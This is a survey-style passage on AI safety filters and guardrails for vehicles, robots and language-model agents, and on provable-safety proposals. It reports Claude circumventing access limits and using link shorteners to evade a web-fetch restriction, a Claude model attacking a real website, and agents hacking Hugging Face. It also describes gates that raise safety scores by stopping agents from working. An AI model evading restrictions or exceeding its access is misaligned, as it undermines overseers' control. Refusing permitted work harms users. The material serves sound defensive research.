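A filter that refuses every action never accepts an unsafe one, so evaluating a filter requires measuring both its error rate and its *conservatism*, the share of safe actions it refuses. In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues proved a lower bound on conservatism that depends on what information the latent state retains.

Suppose a model's latent state includes a vehicle's distance from a wall but not its speed. When the vehicle is 9 m from the wall, holding its speed for one step is safe at 3 m/s and unsafe at 10 m/s. A filter that takes only the latent state and the action as input can't distinguish these cases, so it can block the action in the unsafe case only by also blocking it in the safe one.

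In practice, latent states are lists of continuous numbers that almost never repeat exactly, so the theorem uses *cells* of similar latent states and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Any filter that makes one decision per cell and rejects every recorded unsafe action must also reject at least this share of the safe ones.

Consider 110 recorded actions in three cells:

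| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

To accept no unsafe action, the filter has to refuse everything in B and C, which includes 40 of the 100 safe actions. The overlap is therefore 40%, which is also the smallest share of safe actions the filter can refuse, because it doesn't need to refuse anything else. If the designer tolerates the two unsafe actions in B, the filter refuses only 10% of the safe actions but accepts 20% of the unsafe ones.

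Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a latent filter in the earlier maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block. The first applies a classifier to the planner's own latent state. The second also includes the safety labels in the world model's training. The third adds a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, and leaves the world model unchanged. All three filters used conformal calibration to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions.

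| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions near the block accepted | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 100% | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Labels added to world model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

The filter with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two, and the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. This filter also allowed slightly more collisions, mostly with walls. The other two avoided collisions partly by stopping the ball permanently, in 61% and 68% of the runs with a reachable goal.

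To test whether each latent state retained information about the block, the team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state distinguished the two scenes in 0% of the pairs. Adding safety labels to the world model raised this to only 10%, while using the separate encoder raised it to 86%.

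The theorem doesn't directly limit the filters in the table, because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. This is why the first filter could refuse only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to about 85% for the planner's latent state and 37% for the separate encoder, and it would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. The overlap is therefore useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

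A good latent state isn't enough on its own, either. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and block still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier with the separate encoder did. All the results come from one simulated maze, and the calibration data came from random actions rather than actions chosen by a planner.

### A humanoid robot

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis from the same month, tested learned filters on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall. The filters checked only three commands (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), while the robot's walking controller moved the joints. The filters used a camera, a lidar, or both, and treated any position within 1 m of an obstacle as a failure.

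Li trained the filters in simulation and then tested them in ten arrangements with a bin close to the robot's direct path. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time. Li repeated the tests after training the filters further on 157 recordings from the real robot.

| Sensors | Collisions before further training | Collisions after | Goals reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
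| Lidar | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The choice of sensor mattered more than prediction. When Li added a world model that predicted one step ahead, the further-trained camera-only filter had four collisions instead of five and reached five goals instead of four. The other two filters' collision and goal counts did not change.

With one collision in ten runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 45%. Even the filter with both sensors didn't keep the robot out of the failure set. On average, the robot's closest approach to the centre of the bin was 0.68 m, inside the 1 m limit. Most runs still ended without a collision because Li had set that limit well outside the bin.

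## Language-model agents that predict consequences before acting

The filters described so far check a braking level, a speed or an arm movement. A language-model agent proposes actions in text, which software turns into clicks, commands, emails or robot movements. Its planning problem has the same parts as the vehicle's, but most of them don't have numerical values.

| | Vehicle | Agent using a computer |
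|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Screen contents, plus the files, accounts and servers behind them |
| Action | Braking level | Click, typed command or call to a software tool |
| Predictive model | Two equations | A language model that describes what will change |
| Failure set | Contact with the wall while moving | Anything that a written rule forbids |
| Filter | Raises the braking level | Blocks the action and asks for another |

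The screen shows only part of the state. If an agent deletes some log files, nothing on the screen shows that an auditor will need them next month. A rule such as "do not disclose personal data" also provides no way to measure how close an action is to breaking it, so the designer can't compute a margin. Instead, a second model has to check whether an action would break the rule. Developers call a model used as a filter in this way a *guardrail*.

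### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to get a Python project running. Upgrading the computer's own copy of Python solves the immediate problem, so a guardrail that considers only the current step will probably allow it. But other programs depend on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the whole system.

Their guardrail, from February 2026, tries to catch such delayed effects:

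1. Before the task, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A second language model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, the rules and up to seven recent steps. It writes down what will change on the screen. It also writes whether the action will help or hinder the task later, and whether it may be irreversible.
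4. The second model lists the rules that the action would break, and the guardrail converts this list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at most 0.7, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, SafePred blocks it, explains the risk and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

SafePred's long-term prediction is a short written judgement, which makes it more like the safety value V than a simulated plan. SafePred doesn't predict the intermediate screens, because errors would build up over the steps, as they do in other models.

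In one test, an agent had written a script that needed an administrator's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt, gave this a score of 0.8 and blocked it. The agent then waited for the user to enter the real password.

SafePred can also give high scores to actions that aren't dangerous. It gave 0.8 to an agent that kept clicking the same bookmark button without effect, because this broke the rule about serving the task. The guardrail therefore corrects ordinary mistakes too, which probably explains part of its effect on task completion.

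The table shows results for an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may make a harmful mistake or encounter a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hid in a document or web page. WASP tests prompt injections on websites. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that judges actions without predicting their later effects.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed rules | WASP: completed task |
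|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 92% | 17% | 89% | 62% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

The evidence on delayed risks is more limited. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with such risks, and the agent without a guardrail already followed the rules in 93.2% of them. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. The guardrail roughly tripled the average time, from 79 to 233 seconds, and nearly doubled the number of *tokens*, the pieces of text that the models process.

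### Replacing the text with a latent state

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a guardrail that avoids this overhead by predicting in a latent space. It uses a fixed language model only to turn the task, observations and actions into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network then keeps a latent state of constant size, so a check takes no longer late in a run than at the start.

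For each proposed action, the network predicts the next latent state and computes two scores from it. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately. The other estimates whether the run is heading towards harm, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and finally creates a public link. In training, the second score's target is 1 at the harmful step, and

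e^(−(k − 1)/ρ)

when the harm is k steps away, up to a maximum distance. With ρ = 2, the targets one, two and three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

DreamGuard combines the first score, p₁, with two running averages of the second, p₂ and p₃. With a weight w for each, the usual form of this combination is

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

If the weights are 1 and the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, S is 0.79, so several weak signs can combine into a strong one. DreamGuard blocks an action if p₁ is above one threshold and pauses the agent if S is above another. It sets both thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

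Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, which consist mostly of immediate hazards.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs stopped | DreamGuard: safe runs interrupted | SafePred: unsafe runs stopped | SafePred: safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
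| SafetyDrift | 96% | 4% | 37% | 44% |
| AgentDojo | 77% | 29% | 34% | 5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74% | 14% | 38% | 1% |
| ASSE-Security | 77% | 10% | 15% | 31% |

DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. But its false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 29% on AgentDojo, whose runs are unlike those used for calibration. The detection rates on SafetyDrift are all multiples of 1/27, so that test probably included only 27 unsafe runs.

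SafePred does much worse here than in its own paper, partly because the measures differ. In the OS-Harm tests, a run in which the agent would have followed the rules anyway counts as a success, whereas detection here is measured only on unsafe runs.

In a DreamGuard test on ASSE-Security, prediction mainly reduced false alarms. When the network scored the present latent state instead of the predicted next one, it stopped about as many unsafe runs (76% instead of 77%) but interrupted 25% of safe runs instead of 10%.

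### No prediction, advice or a gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could ask a predictor for a prediction and was free to ignore the answer. In the third, a gate like SafePred's checked the agent's actions and blocked the risky ones. In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

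HarnessAudit tests agents on digital office work with limits on access and information sharing, and scores safety and completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench tests agents on simulated household tasks. Its safety figure here is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety, and its completion figure measures completion regardless of safety.

| Environment and agent | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
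|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAudit, Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| HarnessAudit, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| HarnessAudit, GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| HarnessAudit, GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| IS-Bench, Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| IS-Bench, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
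| IS-Bench, GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| IS-Bench, GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents on HarnessAudit, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. On IS-Bench it helped only Gemini. Running with the gate took 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on HarnessAudit, and 3.2 times as many on IS-Bench.

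Advice had no consistent effect. The agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit runs and at most 16% of IS-Bench runs. On HarnessAudit, they usually changed their proposed action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested advice on IS-Bench, yet its safety figure was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. The predictions can't have caused the difference, but the offer of advice may have.

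### How well the models foresee risk

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs. Each predictor had to judge whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The later action was up to six actions ahead on HarnessAudit and up to three on IS-Bench.

Many predictors had high accuracy but poor *recall*, the share of risky actions that they detect. If 5 of 100 actions are risky and a model detects 2 of them with no false alarms, its accuracy is 97% but its recall is 40%. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Recall did not decline steadily in every model, and it stayed more stable in one model trained to simulate agents' environments.

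Predicting further ahead is harder for language-model agents than for the vehicle. The vehicle's model receives the whole braking sequence, but these agents' predictors must also predict what the agent will do next. If they get the agent's action wrong, that counts as an error even if they predict each action's effects well.

### Why a gate can work with a useless explanation

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the gate's output. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit.

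| Output of the gate | Decision to block | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | From the prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | From the prediction | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Action tried out in a copy of the environment | From the observed result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With Qwen, safety stayed high even when the explanation was nonsense. However, in this and three of the other four corruptions tested, the gate kept its original judgement of whether the action was risky. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen could behave more safely without a useful explanation, but it does not show that the gate could work without a useful prediction. Losing the explanation reduced completion, probably because the agent learned that its action was unacceptable but not how to fix it. With Gemini,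 three of the corruptions that kept the gate's judgement lowered both safety and completion.

Only the reversed prediction changed which actions the gate blocked. If 95 of 100 proposed actions are safe and the original gate judges all 100 correctly, the reversed gate blocks those 95 and allows the 5 risky ones. The agent then gets very little done, which leaves few opportunities to break a rule. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety under this gate and 4.7 for completion.

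A gate can raise the safety score by detecting dangerous actions or by stopping the agent from doing much. With Qwen, the normal gate probably worked mostly by detecting dangerous actions, since completion hardly fell. The study did not test a gate that blocked the same share of actions at random, which would help separate the two effects.

Correct information about one action doesn't make the whole run safe, because trying out each action in a copy of the environment shows its immediate result but not whether the agent can still finish safely. In one IS-Bench run, the gate blocked an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off. The simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor estimated the risk of the second attempt at 0.45, and the gate allowed it although the strip was still live. Each new proposal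 is another opportunity for such an error, as when a planner tries many plans.

### Robots directed by language models

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six language models as planners for robot arms. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some requests are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. In other tasks, the direct route for a cup of water passes over a laptop, a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell, or a note on the table contains a prompt injection. The remaining tasks test whether the model remembers relevant facts, such as an allergy the user mentioned earlier. The benchmark counts carrying a knife over someone's hand as harm even if no one is hurt.

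The LEASH guardrail adds three gates. The first checks the user's request against the camera images and can end the task. The second checks each proposed movement. The third pauses a long movement just before the gripper opens or pours, because a release that was safe when the movement began may no longer be safe. At each gate, a fast decision model returns a safety score instead of writing an explanation. It scores the action directly from the images, without predicting what the scene will look like afterwards.

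| Planner | Simulated runs with harm | With LEASH | Real runs with harm, out of 13 | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 | 5 |

With LEASH, harm fell for every planner, and the share of tasks completed or refused safely rose. LEASH added 1.7% to the average time in simulation for the two strongest GPT planners. No harm occurred in thirteen real runs, but so few runs can't rule out a true harm rate of up to about 21%.

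The gates may not account for all of the improvement in safety, because LEASH also gives the planner 13 written safety rules that the planners without LEASH did not receive. In simulation, the first gate blocked only about half of the dangerous requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. With these two planners, more than 99.9% of the movements and releases that the gates approved were safe. Weaker planners proposed more dangerous actions, and the gates approved more of them. The second gate approved at least 25 unsafe movements by GPT-6 Luna.

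A robot that acts often can make many mistakes even if its error rate is low. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.9%, it would make 10.

The planners could also be too cautious. With LEASH, the four that caused no harm on the real arm each handled 11 of the 13 tasks successfully. None managed to move a cleaver around the hand of a mannequin standing in for a person, or put a knife down beside it. In simulation without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra safely completed 30 of 36 runs of similar tasks.

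### Rules in the prompt and limits outside the model

Suppose a company doesn't want an agent to email customer data to outsiders. It can write this rule in the agent's prompt, but the agent may overlook it or follow a contrary instruction in a document. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to ignore the safety rules it was given. The company can also have a second model read every email before it goes out. The agent can't override this check, but the second model may misjudge an email. The company can also configure the mail server to reject every outside address. This works regardless of what either model concludes, but it also blocks harmless messages and doesn't stop the agent from uploading the data to a public website.

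Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of unintended actions by its model Claude. In some cases, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

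Blocking one action leaves a planner's goal in place, so the planner has a reason to look for another route. SafePred relies on this when it asks an agent for a safer alternative. But the next route may be just as unacceptable, so a restriction has to cover the forbidden result, not only one way of reaching it. For example, a shortened link to a forbidden page can pass a filter that checks only the address in the request.

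Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This one change closes all routes to live websites but makes the tests less realistic.

Such a limit works only if someone has put it in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes earlier tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website. The instructions had given the model a false picture of what its actions would do, and no barrier outside the model prevented the damage.

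Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike SafePred, it does not let the agent try another approach. It can still miss attempts.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for robot safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Such a zone could keep a knife away from someone's hand, but it wouldn't keep a phone out of a bowl of water, because that requires recognising the objects.

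## Proposals to build general AI agents around a model, a goal and constraints

SafePred, DreamGuard and LEASH add a check to existing agents. Some researchers want to build general agents the way a designer builds the braking vehicle, starting from an explicit model, a goal and a list of things that must not happen. Their proposals differ mainly in where the model comes from and whether they require proof that the agent is safe.

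| Proposal | Who supplies the model | Who states the constraints | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture (David Dalrymple, 2022) | Scientists with AI assistants | The people affected | The whole policy, before use |
| Guaranteed Safe AI (Dalrymple and 16 others, 2024) | Experts, AI systems or both | Ideally a public process | The AI or each of its outputs, with a numerical guarantee |
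| Objective-driven AI (Yann LeCun, 2022) | A neural network trained largely on video | The designers | The predicted costs of each plan, during use |
| Cautious predictor (Yoshua Bengio, 2024) | A neural network that weighs many theories | Whoever defines harm | The estimated probability of harm from each action, during use |

### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, published this plan in December 2022. Scientists and AI assistants would write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, in a form people can read and criticise. The people affected would state what they want and what they want to avoid. An AI system would then search for a policy that the model predicts will do well by these wishes. Before anyone used the policy, a program would have to prove limits on how badly the policy could do.

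Dalrymple did not intend the result as an everyday assistant. It was to be powerful enough to end the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AI, and so give people time to find a lasting solution. The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- Scientific sufficiency: people can build a model that they fully understand and that is accurate enough for this task.
- Deontic sufficiency: there is a short list of readable conditions that make a catastrophe very unlikely if the policy meets them all.
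- Model-checking feasibility: a program can prove that a policy meets those conditions in the model.
- Time-bounded optimisation: training can produce a system that stops pursuing its goal after a set time. This would provide a shutdown timer, though not a shutdown button.

The second hypothesis doesn't require a complete theory of human values. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple hoped to define similar limits using boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. A rule against crossing them could forbid violence and pandemics, but it could not express the goal of curing cancer, because a cure also has to cross the body's boundary.

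When nobody knows the right probability, the model also has to represent that ignorance with a set of probability distributions, and a policy has to be acceptable under all of them. Suppose the designer of the vehicle knows only that the road is icy on 1% to 5% of trips, and accepts a crash on at most 1% of trips. On icy roads, late braking causes a crash on 60% of trips and early braking on 10%. Neither causes crashes on dry roads. A designer who guesses that 1.5% of trips are icy calculates a crash rate of 0.9% for late braking and allows it. But if 5% of trips are icy, the rate is 3%, so late braking is not acceptable under the whole set. Early braking is acceptable, since its crash rate is at most 0.5%. A designer who planned only for the worst case would assume ice on every trip and reject both.

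The set of models has to be wide enough to include a true one, but narrow enough that some useful policy satisfies the safety constraints under every model in it. Most of the difficulty in the plan is finding such a set for the real world.

Turan, Collins and colleagues, who included Dalrymple, planned to begin with much smaller problems, such as dividing a budget. In their simplest version, the world model is a panel of experts who write down what they expect from each option. Participants name the features they care about and give each a weight. Software then looks for a compromise by *Nash bargaining*, which seeks the largest product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose three options are worth 10 and 0, 7 and 7, or 0 and 10 to two people, and that without an agreement a coin toss decides which of them chooses, so each can expect 5. The second option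 gives both a gain of 2, while each of the others leaves one person with less than 5.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a numerical guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that gets closer to such a limit as more computing is used. These approaches don't require understanding how the AI works internally.

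They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | A language-model agent with no separate predictor |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | DINO-WM |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have written | Bengio's predictor |
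| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The vehicle's equations, with probabilities for brake strength |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | A chip model derived from the physics of its parts |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that a program never commands braking above 5 m/s² |

Level 5 is possible only for properties that don't depend on how the world responds. The proof in the last row doesn't show that 5 m/s² is enough to stop the vehicle. A single system can mix levels, for example by using an audited model of its own machinery and a weaker model of the people around it.

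Similar scales run from 0 to 7 for specifications and from 0 to 10 for verifiers. SafePred's rules, which a language model interprets, would be at level 2 of the specification scale. A level 7 specification would contain everything people might want in any situation. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three verifier levels as strong: a known limit on what the tests have missed, a sound limit on the probability of failure, and a proof short enough for people to read.

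A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. The solver that certified the small race car worked at a high verifier level, but its proof covered only a neural network's approximation of the car.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, proposed a design that requires no proof. A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a planner searches for the actions with the lowest *task cost*, subject to *guardrail costs* on every predicted state. LeCun (2023) called the multi-step version identical to model predictive control and said it could plan for the average case or the worst case.

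How safe this is depends on whether the planner treats the guardrails as hard constraints or as penalties. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun says that guardrails implement safety constraints but labels them as costs in the diagrams. If the planner adds all the costs together, the guardrails are penalties, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them.

The full design plans at several levels, each with its own guardrails. In LeCun's example, someone in an office at New York University wants to go to Paris. The upper level plans to go to the airport, and the lower level plans how to reach the street and find a taxi.

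LeCun argues that the model should leave out whatever it cannot predict. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). The comparison is less reassuring for safety, because an unpredictable detail can still matter, like the independently moving object that faded from H-JEPA's upper levels.

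The original 2022 design also gives the agent an *intrinsic cost*. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, this is a hard-wired function that turns each state of the world into a number, and the agent plans to minimise the total over time. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem centred on this function. Training can't change the function, but it may still be wrong, and a better planner can't make up for an error in it.

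In April, LeCun presented LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, whose training data included a million hours of video. Planners that use such models mostly minimise the distance to a goal image and have no failure set. Other researchers have begun to add constraints. The SLS² planner in *Pixels to Proofs* builds on LeWorldModel. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) adds two networks to a trained joint-embedding model. One predicts the robot's motion relative to its surroundings, and the other finds unsafe regions in the current camera image. A shield with a backup policy then checks both the candidate plans and the final one. The robot succeeded in 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% of runs in three sets of tests, with no observed violations. The paper's safety proof, however, covers only a single plan that the robot executes without replanning, and only the moments between blocks of actions.

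LeCun regards the remaining risks as ordinary engineering problems. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He answered that the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. By his account, a goal without adequate constraints caused the incident, which supports the case for guardrails but also shows that a leading laboratory can get the constraints wrong.

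### Bengio's cautious predictor

Bengio wants to separate prediction from action. In his proposal, a predictor with no goals of its own estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The predictive guardrails that researchers now test on language-model agents have a similar structure, but they usually rely on a single model's prediction. Bengio's predictor would assign probabilities to many theories of how the world works, according to how well each explains the data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a large neural network could learn to sample from these theories, and its errors would shrink as training continues.

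Averaging over the theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose a theory with a probability of 2% predicts that an action will cause harm half the time, while all the others predict no harm. The average probability of harm is only 1%, but if the unlikely theory is true, the real probability is 50%.

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues therefore derived limits on the probability of harm under the true theory, which nobody knows. One result can be put as follows. Let w be the probability that the predictor gives the true theory before it sees any data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δw, however much data arrives. As long as that holds,

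P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory whose probability is at least δw

This is because 1 divided by the true theory's probability does not increase on average as data comes in, so its chance of ever growing to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. For w = 1% and δ = 5%, the guardrail has to consider every theory with a probability of at least 0.05% and block the action if any of them predicts too much harm.

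This limit holds only if the true theory is among those considered, and the designer must assume a minimum value for w. It also assumes exact probabilities, which a neural network only approximates. With such a low threshold, some far-fetched theory will often predict harm, so the guardrail may block many safe actions until data has ruled those theories out. The limit applies to one action at a time, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher.

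In 2025, Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions instead of pursuing goals. It could assist researchers or act as a guardrail for other AI systems. That year Bengio also founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

An agent with internet access might exploit a software flaw that nobody else has discovered, and a model of the agent's effects would somehow have to allow for that. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier takes into account. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to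 model. But even if the AI can predict the world, people may not be able to write down and audit the same knowledge.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things each person might do and verifying the system against all of them. This keeps the model readable, but if the set is too wide, no useful policy passes verification, which is the usual drawback of worst-case planning.

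Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, suggests that AI could write models as needed. For example, when a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, a language model would write a short program describing the new situation. A model checker would test the program against the robot's rules and report any violations, and the language model would then revise the program. The checker also should not certify a shortcut if the robot has no data on the forklifts that use it. This is a research agenda, not a working system, and Delgrange warns that the programs may be inconsistent.

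### Can anyone specify harm?

Specifications are much harder to write for some tasks than for others. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification can require that both versions behave identically and that the new one not have certain security flaws. For a household robot, Dalrymple and colleagues give an example that requires only that no harm come to people, and it leaves out the hard part, which is defining harm. They accept that a proxy for harm can fail when a strong planner optimises against it. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, that designers can start with narrow tasks or deliberately strict rules, and that AI can help find cases where two draft specifications give different results.

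Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a general formula. It requires that

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 0.0001

The comparison keeps the formula from attributing to the AI harm that would have happened anyway, but it can also exclude harm the AI should have prevented. If the vehicle is already heading for a pedestrian and "doing nothing" means not braking, then a controller that fails to brake causes no harm by this definition. For a system that is already in charge of something, the designer needs a different baseline, such as what a competent human operator would have done.

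### Does finding the policy already require a dangerous system?

Critics of the Open Agency Architecture object that any system able to find the required policy would already be the kind of AI that the plan is supposed to make safe. Dalrymple responds that only the program that checks the proof needs to be trusted. A proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check, so a short program that people understand can reject a false proof, whoever wrote it. In the 2024 version, AI systems of roughly human ability help to write the model and the specification, and only the policy and its proof may come from much stronger systems. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI trained to find proofs could be limited to learning mathematics and computer science and to interacting with a theorem prover.

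This protects against false proofs but not against a correct proof about a faulty model. A powerful search for policies is likely to find such faults, just as planners exploit errors in learned models. Dalrymple hopes that if a policy would cause harm, at least one distribution in the model's set will predict it, so that the policy fails the test. This again depends on the set being wide enough.

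### What does a proof about a model say about the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001, this is about 37% after 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving at ten steps a second. To guarantee 99% over the same period, e would have to be about 0.00001.

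The true probability of safety may be much higher, since many wrong predictions do no harm. But the bound holds only if e limits the chance of a new error on the path the policy takes, given that the model has been right so far. If the designer knows only that errors occur at each step in at most 0.1% of runs, every error could fall in a different run. After 1,000 steps, every run could then contain an error, so there would be no guarantee of safety.

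Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup system if they appear. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. The bound is still 99% after a period of 10 steps, but it is back to 37% after 100 such periods in a row, unless the checks between them detect errors or improve the model.

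### The Safeguarded AI programme

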